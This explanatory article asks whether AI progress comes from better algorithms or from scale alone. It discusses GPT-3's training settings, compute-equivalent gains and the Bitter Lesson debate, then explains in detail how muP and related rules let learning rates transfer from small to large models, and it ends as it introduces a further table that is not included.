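# Do AI capability gains come from better algorithms or from scale alone?

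## What would it mean for progress to come from scale alone?

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, is still the best-known example supporting the view that artificial intelligence (AI) improves mainly because developers make their models bigger. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a piece of text continues. The network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, up from 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, kept GPT-2's design almost unchanged. The only design change they list is a sparser form of attention in alternate layers. Attention is the operation by which the network relates each word to earlier ones. They described the other changes as "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the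 model, the dataset and the length of training.

GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability that *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes as mostly absent in GPT-2. After seeing such examples, it answered 71.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. This was a higher score than models trained specifically for the task had reached under the same conditions. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report, records that participants found it remarkable that such abilities emerge "merely from scaling model and training data size".

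### What OpenAI changed besides the size

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the network reads text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and guesses each next token. An optimiser then adjusts the weights so that the guess would have been a little better. The pretraining loss is the average error of these guesses, so lower is better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) this process takes. Brown and colleagues count two operations per parameter for each token the network reads, or six once they include the pass that works out how to change the weights. For GPT-3, this gives 6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or 3.14 × 10²³ FLOPs.

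Developers also have to choose some settings before training starts, the hyperparameters. Two of them matter here. The learning rate governs how far each update moves the weights, and the batch size is the amount of text that the network processes between one update and the next. OpenAI trained eight models of the GPT-3 design, all on 300 billion tokens. Four of them show the pattern:

| Parameters | Layers | Width | Batch size (tokens) | Learning rate | Training compute (FLOPs) |
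|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 12 | 768 | 0.5 million | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.25 × 10²⁰ |
| 1.3 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 1 million | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.38 × 10²¹ |
| 13 billion | 40 | 5,140 | 2 million | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.31 × 10²² |
| 175 billion | 96 | 12,288 | 3.2 million | 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.14 × 10²³ |

From the top row to the bottom, compute grows about 1,400-fold, while the learning rate falls tenfold and the batch size grows more than sixfold. Brown and colleagues changed these two settings because earlier research had found that larger models can typically use a larger batch but need a smaller learning rate. To guide the batch size, they measured the gradient noise scale during training, which is roughly how much the suggested update varies from one sample of text to another. They split the larger models across many processors to avoid running out of memory. They also filtered their main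 source of web text from 45 terabytes down to 570 gigabytes, because the raw version tended to be of lower quality than curated text.

None of this amounts to a new kind of network, but it does affect how to read the paper's most famous result, the smooth curve of loss against compute. The curve follows a power law, in which every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same proportion. Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) uses the formula loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048), with C in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. GPT-3 used 3,640 such units, which gives a loss of about 1.73, and ten times as much compute would cut that by roughly 10%. But Brown and colleagues make the law conditional on "making efficient use of training compute", and the points on the curve come from models whose settings researchers had adjusted at each size.

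It is harder to say how much adjusting the learning rate for model size mattered. Testing this directly would have required OpenAI to train the 175-billion-parameter model at the smallest model's learning rate, an expensive run that was likely to go badly. Later work replaced some of this case-by-case adjustment with rules, the best known of which is Maximal Update Parametrization (muP).

### Pricing a method in compute

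Researchers usually compare better methods with bigger runs by measuring both in compute. Suppose an old training recipe needs 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs to reach a certain loss, and a new recipe reaches the same loss with 1 × 10²¹. The new recipe has a compute-equivalent gain of 3, because the old one needs three times as much compute to match it.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function f(C), where the new method using compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method using C. In the example, f(3 × 10²¹) = 3. The gain is scale-invariant if f is the same at every C, in which case one test at any size will reveal it, and scale-dependent if f varies with C. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method whose gain is 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOPs and 1,000 at 10²⁵.

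Davidson and colleagues introduced the measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) for a narrower purpose, to quantify improvements that developers add after the main training. They searched published results for cases where a smaller model with such an improvement beat a larger model without it. If the larger model had used five times the compute, the improvement was equivalent to at least a fivefold increase in compute on that test.

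Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, name algorithms, data and compute as the three drivers of AI progress. They focus on one aspect of algorithmic progress that they consider straightforward to measure, the fall in compute needed to reach *past* capabilities. This measure requires an old method that reached the same goal or would have reached it with more compute. It can't be applied to some old methods, because they would not have reached the goal even with more compute.

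### Three jobs an algorithm can do

The simplest thing an algorithmic improvement can do is save compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation, draws this in its Gradient Updates newsletter as a line of capability against training compute that shifts to the left, so that every level of capability takes less compute by the same factor. Researchers call the actual compute multiplied by that factor effective compute. Suppose a developer uses 100 times as much compute as before and also adopts methods that cut the compute needed by a factor of 10. Effective compute rises 1,000-fold, or three powers of ten, with two from the extra compute and one from the methods. If every algorithmic change worked this way, we could divide progress neatly between algorithms and scale, which in this example would contribute one third and two thirds.

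The contributions of algorithms and scale no longer add up to the total gain when an algorithmic change makes more compute usable. Suppose a training recipe works well up to 10²² FLOPs but then becomes unstable, so that further compute is wasted, and a fix allows runs of 10²⁴ FLOPs to succeed. The improvement depends on both the fix and the hundredfold increase in compute, so removing either would eliminate all of it. By that measure, each accounts for the entire improvement, and a percentage split has no meaning. The compute-equivalent gain can't be calculated either, because no amount of compute lets the old recipe match the new one. At small scales, the fix would show a gain of about 1, meaning almost no improvement, so a laboratory that tested it only there would discard it.

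*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a formula for an extreme version of this dependence. The conventional model sets capabilities equal to A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. In the extreme version, this holds only while A is less than T. Once A reaches T, capabilities stay at T² however much the algorithms improve. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capabilities from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A again to 1,000 has no effect unless T also rises. The model is deliberately exaggerated, but it shows why we can't infer what algorithms or compute would have done alone just from a history in which both rose together. Causation may also run from compute to algorithms, since researchers who expect larger training runs will look for methods that suit them.

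*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) proposes comparing a new algorithm with its predecessor at a baseline level of compute and again at a higher one. An advance is compute-dependent if its benefit appears only at the higher level. This check is sound within limits, but it requires paying for the additional compute.

An algorithm can also open a new way to use compute. The main recent example is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it according to the reward each attempt receives. Pretraining, by contrast, uses compute to make the model better at predicting existing text. Epoch AI counts the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as progress in software. Forethought judges that RL on such reasoning has probably produced the greatest single leap in AI performance of the last few years, but adds that nobody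 has a clean function relating compute to gains from this kind of RL, as there is for pretraining loss.

For a change of this sort, whether progress seems to come from algorithms or scale depends on when you ask. When the method first works, the gain seems to come from the algorithm. Two years later, after developers have multiplied the compute they put into it, most of the further improvement may seem to come from scale, even though there would have been nothing to scale without the method.

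### The case for scale, and the replies

The classic argument for scale is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. Drawing on seventy years of AI research, Sutton claims that general methods that use computation win in the end, by a large margin. He explains that researchers tend to treat the computation available to them as fixed, which leaves building in human knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a system. This helps for a while. But computation keeps getting cheaper, the hand-built knowledge stops yielding gains, and a simpler method that can use more computation overtakes the hand-built one. His examples are chess, where deep search beat the world champion in 1997, Go twenty years later, speech recognition, and computer vision.

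In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton recommends search and learning because these methods keep improving as computation grows. People often cite the essay as a case for scale over ideas, but its conclusion is about which ideas to pursue. Sutton treats learning by self-play as an important step in Go, and he writes that in speech recognition massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". Finding that means is algorithmic work. The essay argues against methods that stop improving with more computation, but it leaves open how much work it takes to find methods that keep improving.

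Gwern goes further in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. His strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have found a scalable architecture, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. He contrasts this with a weak version, which he attributes to the laboratory DeepMind, in which compute matters a great deal but researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece. As evidence for the strong version, he points to GPT-3's unremarkable design. He calls its architecture obsolete and its training method the dumbest possible, and he suspects that even the recurrent networks that preceded the Transformer (the design behind both GPT-2 and GPT-3) would have worked with enough compute and data. On that view the Transformer only saved compute, a claim that researchers can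 at least partly test.

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, restated to Dwarkesh Patel his version of the idea that progress comes from scale, which he calls the Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis and dates to 2017. He says that clever techniques don't matter very much and that only about seven things do: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two items to do with normalization and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside the network stable. He thinks the same account covers reinforcement learning. The list includes matters of method as well as quantities, since the scalable objective and the numerical stability both depend on how the model is trained.

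The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week, in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed to convolutional networks, then the standard tool for labelling images. Their designers had built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, and he argued that a network that had to learn this for itself would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also still design the network and the training regime, and label the data. He thinks human ingenuity has moved elsewhere and Sutton no longer counts it. Sutton had also mentioned convolution, as part of the little built-in structure that modern vision systems retain. They agree that this structure is there but disagree about how much it matters.

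*larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises a different objection. It accepts that the new language models were a huge advance, but argues that most of it was already present in the smallest ones, such as the smallest GPT-2, and that scaling up mainly made existing strengths more reliable. At least one GPT-3 result is hard to explain as a small model's ability becoming more reliable. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Brown and colleagues found that giving examples in a fill-in-the-blank format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% but raised the largest model's by 10%.

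Another view is that scaling is itself a technical achievement. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) models compute as a main determinant of what an AI system can do, but notes in a footnote that large-scale training is in practice a sophisticated engineering challenge, so access to compute does not guarantee a powerful model. One participant in the workshop summarised in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* compared such training runs to particle accelerator experiments, with separate teams for infrastructure, algorithms and testing.

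Hardly anyone would dispute the mild form of this claim. The strong form, that large runs became possible only through particular algorithmic advances, is much more contentious, partly because people disagree about what counts as an algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues include learning-rate schedules, choice of optimiser and the division of compute between parameters and data, along with changes of architecture. By that standard, OpenAI's tenfold cut in the learning rate looks like part of the algorithm, and no large run has ever come from scale alone. But the standard is too broad to settle the argument, because it groups adjustments that any competent team would find in an afternoon of small experiments with advances that took years to discover and without which the large run would have failed. Only the second group seriously rivals a thousandfold increase in compute as an explanation for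 progress. Which group GPT-3's learning rate belongs to depends on how badly a large network trains with a small network's settings, and on whether anyone could have worked out the right settings beforehand.

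## Why do good settings for a small model fail on a large one, and how does muP correct this?

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem with a small image classifier in *Tensor Programs V*. They trained networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures, and varied the width (the number of units in each hidden layer) from 256 to 8,192. Under the standard parametrization, the default rules in common software for setting initial weights and learning rates, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten over that range. The widest network trained very badly or diverged (its loss grew instead of falling) at the rate that suited the narrowest one. When they set up the same networks under muP, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu had derived in earlier theoretical work, the best rate at width 128 was also the best at width 8,192.

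### Why updates grow with width

A dense layer takes n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, and computes each of its outputs as a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. Suppose each input is about 1 in size, with either sign. Before training, the weights are random and independent of the inputs, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel. If the weights were also about 1 in size, the sum would typically be about √n in size, which is 16 for 256 inputs and 91 for 8,192. Developers therefore draw the initial weights with a variance of 1/n. A typical weight then has size 1/√n, and the output starts at about 1 in size whatever the width. The standard parametrization already includes this correction.

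The problem begins with the first update. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. For weight wⱼ the gradient is e × xⱼ, where e is an error signal shared by all the weights that feed the same output. With learning rate η, the weight changes by −η × e × xⱼ. If the same input appears again, this change adds −η × e × xⱼ² to the output. Since xⱼ² is never negative, all n contributions have the same sign, and their sum grows in proportion to n. Other inputs overlap less with the first, but the sum still grows in proportion to n as long as some steady overlap remains.

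Developers usually train large language models with a version of Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's recent average gradient by that gradient's recent typical size. Every weight therefore moves by about the learning rate, η, at each step, whether its gradient is large or small. With n inputs of size 1, one step can change the output by about η × n.

With a learning rate of 0.004, one step at width 256 changes a layer's output by about 0.004 × 256, or 1.02, which is comparable to the output itself. At width 8,192, the same rate changes it by 32.8, which is far larger than what the layer computed before. To hold the change at 1.02, the rate has to fall inversely with width, to 0.004 × 256/8,192 = 0.000125.

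The typical size of the initial weights also falls, from 1/√256 = 0.0625 to 1/√8,192 = 0.0110, but only by a factor of 5.7, compared with 32 for the learning rate. One step therefore moves a typical hidden weight by 6.4% of its initial size in the narrow network but only 1.1% in the wide one. The layer's output still changes by the same amount because more weights move together.

### The rules

The 1/n correction applies to other parts of the network only if they sum over the width. A language model's input weights, its embeddings, are a table with one row of numbers for each token. The network looks up a row without summing anything, so the learning rate can stay the same at every width. Biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs, don't involve a sum over the width either, so their learning rate can also stay the same.

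Output weights turn the last hidden layer into a score for each possible next token. Each score is a sum over the layer's width n, so the learning rate of the output weights has to fall as 1/n. These weights also have to start smaller than in the standard parametrization. Training shifts the hidden activations (the numbers that the layers pass on) in directions that line up with the output weights, so the contributions of the initial weights soon stop cancelling. If those weights started at the standard size of 1/√n, the resulting change in the scores would grow like √n. An initial size of 1/n (a variance of 1/n²) prevents this.

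Attention has a similar problem. To score how relevant one token is to another, the network multiplies a query vector and a key vector entry by entry and adds up the products. For random vectors with d entries, the sum is about √d in size, so Transformers usually divide it by √d. But training makes queries and keys correlated, and the sum then grows in proportion to d, so muP divides by d.

The table compares these rules with the standard ones. The middle columns show how each setting changes with width, omitting constant factors. Developers usually choose those factors so that the two schemes match at a base width, which is 256 here.

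| Setting | Standard parametrization | muP with Adam | muP example, width 256 → 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input weights: initial variance | constant | constant | unchanged |
| Input weights: learning rate | constant | constant | 0.004 → 0.004 |
| Biases: initial variance | constant, usually 0 | constant, usually 0 | unchanged |
| Biases: learning rate | constant | constant | 0.004 → 0.004 |
| Hidden weights: initial variance | 1/n | 1/n | typical size 0.0625 → 0.0110 |
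| Hidden weights: learning rate | constant | 1/n | 0.004 → 0.000125 |
| Output weights: initial variance | 1/n | 1/n² | typical size 0.0625 → 0.00195 |
| Output weights: learning rate | constant | 1/n | 0.004 → 0.000125 |
| Attention scores: divisor | √d | d | 32 times larger if d grows with the width |

For plain gradient descent, muP uses the same initial variances as for Adam but different learning rates. The rates grow like n for input weights and biases, stay constant for hidden weights, and fall as 1/n for output weights. Plain gradient descent takes steps proportional to the gradient, and under muP the gradients of the input and hidden weights shrink like 1/n. Hidden weights need steps of that size, so their rate can stay constant. Input weights need steps that don't shrink, so their rate must grow like n to compensate. Adam's rescaling removes the shrinkage, so its rate for input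 weights doesn't have to grow.

A team that keeps the standard parametrization can also prevent the blow-up by lowering the learning rate of the whole network as it grows, as OpenAI roughly did with its GPT-3 models. But this also slows learning in the parts that never needed a lower rate. Yang, Hu and colleagues argue that in a wide enough model, the embeddings then hardly learn at all. Their Transformer at width 8,192 did worse under the standard parametrization than under muP, even when the standard version used the best single learning rate they had found for it.

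The embeddings may account for most of the difference. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, compared muP with a standard parametrization whose global learning rate already falls as 1/n. For a language model that trains with AdamW (Adam plus weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero), four differences then remain:

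- the embedding learning rate
- the learning rate of the normalization layers, which rescale activations
- the initial size of the output weights
- the attention divisor

In tests of all 16 combinations, restoring the faster embedding learning rate alone made the standard parametrization transfer almost as well as muP, and slowing the embeddings under muP brought back the training instabilities. This weakens the case that muP was an indispensable discovery, since a team could find one faster learning rate by accident, without any theory. But it also supports the diagnosis that a single global learning rate can't suit every layer of a wide network.

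### Checking and using the rules

The rules are easy to get wrong in code, and a mistake may not show until a large run goes badly. Yang, Hu and colleagues recommend a coordinate check, in which the developer builds the same network at many widths, trains each for a few steps, and records the average size of the entries in every activation vector. If the implementation is correct, these sizes stay about the same as the width grows. If the entries in some vector steadily grow or shrink with width, the settings of a nearby layer are wrong.

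The researchers trained a Transformer for four Adam steps and measured how far its output scores, attention scores and word embeddings moved from their starting values. Under the standard parametrization, the changes in both kinds of scores grew sharply with width after a single step, while the embeddings moved by the same amount at every width. Lowering the global learning rate enough to control the scores would therefore have made the embeddings learn too slowly. Under muP, the changes in all three stayed level as width increased.

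Once the check passes, the developer tunes a small proxy model and copies its settings to the large one, using muP's rules to adjust for width. The settings that carry over include the learning rate and its schedule, Adam's averaging constants, and the constant factors on initial weights and layer outputs. Dropout and other settings that mainly prevent overfitting do not carry over well, because the right amount depends on both model size and how much data there is, and muP's rules account only for size.

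### The infinite-width argument

The mathematics of infinitely wide networks gives a reason to expect results at width 256 to hold at width 8,192. *Tensor Programs V* introduces it with a toy problem in which we add n independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, multiply the sum by c, and choose c to minimize the average of some function of the result. If we write c as α/√n, the scaled sum approaches a bell curve with standard deviation α as n grows, by the central limit theorem. The best α therefore hardly depends on n when n is large.

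If the best α is 1, the right multiplier is 0.0625 for 256 numbers and 0.0110 for 8,192. Copying 0.0625 to the larger problem would make the sum 5.7 times too big, but copying α works. In this analogy, the multiplier c stands for a learning rate, and muP amounts to expressing it in units that, like α, carry over from a small model to a large one.

Rescaling only one setting is not enough. If two multipliers add together and only one has the right units, the best value of that one has to compensate for the other, so it changes as n grows. This is why muP adjusts initial sizes and attention as well as learning rates.

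Yang and Hu's theory covers every scheme in which a layer's multiplier, initial weight size and learning rate each scale as a power of the width. As the width goes to infinity, some of these schemes diverge, and in others the network's output never changes during training. The rest fall into two regimes, and Yang and Hu proved that no scheme belongs to both.

Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) explain in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that in the lazy, or kernel, regime, the weights barely move from their starting values and the features (the patterns of activation that hidden layers use to represent an input) stay essentially frozen. Training only finds a good way to combine the initial random features. In the other regime, the features adapt to the data. Yang, Hu and colleagues give the example of word2vec, an early method for learning word representations, where the lazy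 limit performs trivially and ordinary finite networks do far better. A language model that could not learn features would be of little use, so a scheme for wide language models has to keep them out of the lazy regime.

muP belongs to the feature-learning regime, and the word "maximal" distinguishes it from other schemes there. Under muP, every weight matrix changes as much as it can without making activations blow up. In any other feature-learning scheme, at least one matrix changes too little, and at infinite width it might as well stay at its random starting values. Its learning rate then has no effect in the limit, although it matters in a real network, so the limit is a poor guide to the best setting. Yang, Hu and colleagues conclude that muP is the only scheme of this type that allows transfer across width. Yang and Littwin later extended the theory to Adam and similar optimisers, as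 *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) recounts, and found the same uniqueness there.

*Tensor Programs V* gives some practical advice for small proxies because they are far from infinite width. At the start of training, random output weights give the network's scores a variance of about 1/n. This variance vanishes in a large model but can be noticeable in a small one, so the small model may begin training differently. Starting the output weights at exactly zero removes the mismatch. The paper also recommends keeping the query and key vectors fairly long in the proxy, because short ones made the best settings hard to find.

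### Does the best learning rate really stay put?

Yang, Hu and colleagues write that maximal feature learning theoretically guarantees transfer at sufficient width. Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, regards their argument as a heuristic and says that, to his knowledge, nobody had proved the claim for networks of several layers. The theory shows that for any fixed learning rate, training approaches a limit as the width grows. Transfer also requires the *best* learning rate to approach a limit, and that limit must be above zero. The curve of loss against learning rate can converge while its lowest point still moves, for instance if the bottom is nearly flat. The starting weights are also random, which makes the loss and its lowest point random.

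Hayou proves that the best learning rate transfers across widths under muP for deep linear networks, which stack weight matrices with nothing nonlinear between them. He trains them by plain gradient descent on a fixed dataset and keeps the input and output weights at their starting values. After one step, the network's output is a polynomial in the learning rate η, with degree equal to the number of trained layers, L. Under muP, the coefficients of η² and higher powers shrink towards zero as the width n grows. The loss therefore approaches a parabola in η, whose lowest point is easy to find. For a single training example whose squared input values average k, the best rate converges to 1/(L × k). The gap between the best rate and this limit shrinks like 1/√n, so making the network four times as wide cuts the gap by about half.

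He then extends the result to any fixed number of steps. Under the standard parametrization, by contrast, the best learning rate after one step goes to zero as the width grows. The proof is an advance, but its setting is still far from a Transformer trained with Adam. Six months later, Kalra and Barkeshli still call existing theory inadequate to explain why muP transfers so well.

Transfer saves compute only if the best learning rate settles at a smaller width than the loss does. The proxy has to be wide enough for its best learning rate to have settled, but if its loss had settled too, there would be no point in training the large model. A full proof that the best learning rate converges would not establish that it settles first. *Tensor Programs V* calls this a theoretical puzzle and leaves it unsolved.

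Transfer is useful when the best learning rate converges fast enough, relative to the loss, as width n grows. Suppose that the loss approaches its limit like n^(−a) and the best learning rate approaches its own like n^(−b). Near the bottom of a smooth curve, a small error in the learning rate raises the loss in proportion to the square of the error, so using the small proxy model's rate raises the loss by about n^(−2b). If 2b is larger than a, this increase is small compared with the improvement still to come from extra width. Kalra and Barkeshli extend this condition to cases where the curve around the optimum becomes sharper or flatter with width, and muP meets it comfortably in their measurements.

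*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) argues that a weak form of transfer follows from convergence alone. In synthetic examples, however, this weak form did not bring the large savings that developers often see in practice. The paper conjectures that useful transfer also needs training to have a simple structure, in which relatively few directions of change account for most of the improvement. Its experiments with gradient descent and Adam found signs of this structure.

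The derivation also rests on three assumptions that, according to Kalra and Barkeshli, large training runs violate. It treats the number of training steps as small compared with the width, whereas real runs take far more steps than a layer has units. It keeps the dataset fixed while the model grows, whereas developers usually increase both. It assumes that weight updates line up fully with the activations they act on, but in practice the alignment is low early in training and never becomes complete. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) describes earlier experiments that cast doubt on the alignment assumption and led to a different set of rules that work at least as well as muP in practice.

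Training length is especially hard to handle. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) points out that the limiting problem itself changes as runs get longer, and researchers are still working out the conditions for fast transfer in very simple networks. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that muP helps mainly early in training, and that developers have to adjust weight decay to make the benefit last.

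### Adding layers instead of width

Hayou's formula for the best learning rate has the number of layers in its denominator, so even in his simple networks, a rate that transfers across width does not transfer across depth. Transformers need their own depth rule. Each block computes something from the running state h and adds the result back to it, so after L blocks the state is the sum of L contributions. As with the earlier sum over inputs, random contributions partly cancel and add up to about √L, while contributions that training has pushed in a common direction add up to about L.

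Depth rules therefore multiply each block's contribution by L^(−α) before adding it, where α lies between 0.5 and 1:

h(next) = h + L^(−α) × block(h)

With α = 0.5, the random contributions at the start of training stay bounded, but the learning rate under Adam also has to fall as 1/√L to limit the updates. With α = 1, the factor of 1/L already limits the updates, so the learning rate doesn't need to change with depth.

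Yang and others argued that no value of α allows true transfer across depth and that 0.5 works best in practice. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue instead for α = 1 and call the resulting scheme CompleteP. Besides the factor of 1/L, CompleteP adapts the rules for biases, normalization layers, weight decay and a small stabilising constant in Adam.

Their theoretical argument for α = 1 is that it avoids laziness. When both weights change in a block that multiplies two weights together, the change in output has a linear part, from each weight's change on its own, and a product part, from the two changes combined. The linear part has size 1/L for any α, and the product part has size L^(α−2), so the ratio of the product part to the linear part is L^(α−1). With α = 0.5 this ratio is 1/√L, which falls to a tenth at 100 layers, so the deeper the network, the closer each block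 is to being linear in its own weights. With α = 1 the ratio doesn't depend on depth, so a deep network's blocks learn in the same way as a shallow network's, which gives more reason to expect the same settings to suit both.

Dey and colleagues trained Transformers with 2 to 128 layers and found that the best learning rate and initial weight size shifted with depth under the standard parametrization, muP and α = 0.5, but stayed the same under CompleteP. These runs used 300 million tokens each. In longer runs, with 20 tokens per parameter, the exact learning rate mattered much less, though CompleteP still reached the lowest loss.

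The savings depend heavily on the shape of the model. For models with about 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings, CompleteP gave these results against muP:

| Shape | Loss, muP | Loss, CompleteP | Compute saved | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, width 1,984 (best shape tested) | 2.302 | 2.286 | 11.8% | 1.13 |
| 179 layers, width 832 (deepest tested) | 2.386 | 2.330 | 34.4% | 1.52 |

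The larger gain comes from the 179-layer model, a shape that a developer seeking low loss would not choose, because even with CompleteP its loss is higher than that of the 32-layer model with muP. For an ordinary model the gain is therefore closer to 1.13. That figure may be imprecise, because the curve used to estimate these savings was fitted to only three model sizes.

CompleteP also allows a wider range of model shapes. Earlier scaling research, using the standard parametrization, found that the best width was about 100 times the number of layers, and many later models followed it. Dey and colleagues point out that the deeper models in such comparisons were at a disadvantage because their settings did not suit their depth. At 1.5 billion parameters, they found that CompleteP keeps the loss within 1% of the best even when the width is only about 12 times the number of layers, while muP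 does so only down to about 39 times. Narrow, deep models are slower to run, but they can suit hardware with little memory, which can load one layer at a time.

### Unit-scaled muP

Two sets of rules can look different and still describe the same training run. Suppose a developer multiplies a layer's weights by some factor θ whenever the network uses them, and divides both their initial size and their Adam learning rate by θ. These changes cancel, so the network computes exactly the same thing at every step. Published tables of muP's rules often seem to disagree because the rules can take several equivalent forms.

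muP keeps activations at a steady size but does not fix what that size should be. In *u-μP*, Blake, Eichenberg and colleagues (2024) use this freedom to make networks easier to train with low-precision numbers, which take less memory and computation but cover a narrower range of values. In the GPT-3-style run in *Tensor Programs V*, the muP model kept diverging in 16-bit arithmetic and had to use 32-bit, although the comparison run with the original settings trained successfully in 16-bit.

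Unit-scaled muP, or u-muP, starts all weights at a typical size of 1 and puts the width correction into the multipliers. A hidden layer of width n gets a weight multiplier of 1/√n and a learning rate proportional to 1/√n, which is equivalent to muP's initial size of 1/√n and rate of 1/n. Activations and gradients also start at about 1, near the middle of the number format's range. This let Blake and colleagues run most matrix multiplications in an 8-bit format with little loss of quality.

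u-muP also simplifies the search for good settings. Under muP, the best learning rate depends on the initial weight size, because the ratio between them determines how much a step changes a weight. So researchers have often had to try a hundred or more random combinations of settings on the proxy model. In u-muP the initial size doesn't need tuning, and a search over the learning rate alone came close to the best loss.

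They also let the embedding learning rate fall as 1/√n, whereas muP keeps it constant, and report better results at large widths. Kalra and Barkeshli found that a rate falling as 1/n makes embeddings learn too slowly and that muP's constant rate works well, so the best exponent for this layer is still uncertain.

Blake and colleagues also found that muP's transfer can depend on the rest of the training recipe. They reproduced stable transfer in a setup like the one in *Tensor Programs V*, with a constant learning rate and many passes over a small dataset. With a more typical recipe, modelled on the Llama language models, the best learning rate under muP changed with width again. To prevent this, they had to remove the trainable weights from the normalization layers and make the strength of weight decay independent of the learning rate.

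## Does hyperparameter transfer hold up in large training runs, and did they need it?

To check whether a transferred learning rate is the best one, a developer has to train the large model several times at different rates. Few can afford this. Developers typically train a frontier model at full size only once, according to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026). One researcher has run such a check at 10 billion parameters. For larger models, the evidence is mostly that training went smoothly and the finished model did well on benchmarks.

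### The 2022 experiments

In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues compared two ways of tuning a translation model with 40 million parameters, either directly or through a smaller proxy under muP. The same compute budget allowed 5 random combinations of settings on the full model or 64 on a proxy a quarter as wide. Over 25 repetitions, the median BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, was 35.33 with the proxy and 35.00 with direct tuning. When they copied the proxy's settings under the standard parametrization, training diverged. The software's default settings scored 35.40, however, so muP roughly matched what earlier developers had found for this model.

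The next target was BERT-large, a 350-million-parameter model that learns by filling in missing words. The proxy had 13 million parameters, and the team tried 256 hyperparameter combinations on it, each for a tenth of the full training length. This search used about as much compute as pretraining BERT-large once, though the team also used the resulting settings for the smaller BERT-base. BERT-large's test loss fell from 1.731 with the published settings to 1.683 with the new ones. Copying settings without muP again made training diverge.

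The largest target was the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The proxy had the same 32 layers, but its width was cut from 4,096 to 256, which left about 40 million parameters. The hyperparameter search used 7% as much compute as pretraining the target. The muP model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a new run with OpenAI's original settings, and performed about as well as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 across the test suite.

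The researchers disclosed two flaws in that comparison. The muP model encoded word positions relative to one another, while the comparison run used absolute positions by mistake. The muP run also needed higher numerical precision. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (Lingle, 2024) adds that the learning rate schedules differed too. It's therefore unclear how much of the 0.05 improvement came from muP. No one tried other learning rates on the 6.7-billion-parameter model, so although the experiment showed that the transferred settings were good, it didn't establish that they were the best.

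### A sweep at 10 billion parameters

Lingle, an independent researcher, did try other rates. He trained Transformers at four widths on 190 billion tokens each and recorded the validation loss at several base learning rates. The base rate applies at width 128, and muP's rules set the rates for wider networks.

| Parameters | Width | 0.0039 | 0.0078 | 0.0156 | 0.031 | 0.0625 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
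| 2 million | 128 | 3.791 | 3.768 | **3.766** | 3.773 | 3.814 |
| 40 million | 512 | 3.016 | 2.996 | **2.983** | 2.985 | 3.004 |
| 600 million | 2,048 | 2.513 | 2.477 | 2.459 | **2.456** | 2.466 |
| 10 billion | 8,192 | 2.238 | 2.190 | 2.167 | **2.161** | 2.169 |

The best base learning rate doubled somewhere between 40 million and 600 million parameters. But using the smallest model's best rate on a model more than 4,000 times larger would have raised the larger model's loss by only 0.006.

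Lingle also changed one part of the training setup at a time, in models of up to 1.2 billion parameters trained on 33 billion tokens. Transfer still worked after most of the changes, including a different learning rate schedule, batches four times larger or smaller, and several newer layer designs. It failed in four cases. The last two columns compare the 1.2-billion-parameter model's loss at the smallest model's best learning rate with its loss at its own best rate.

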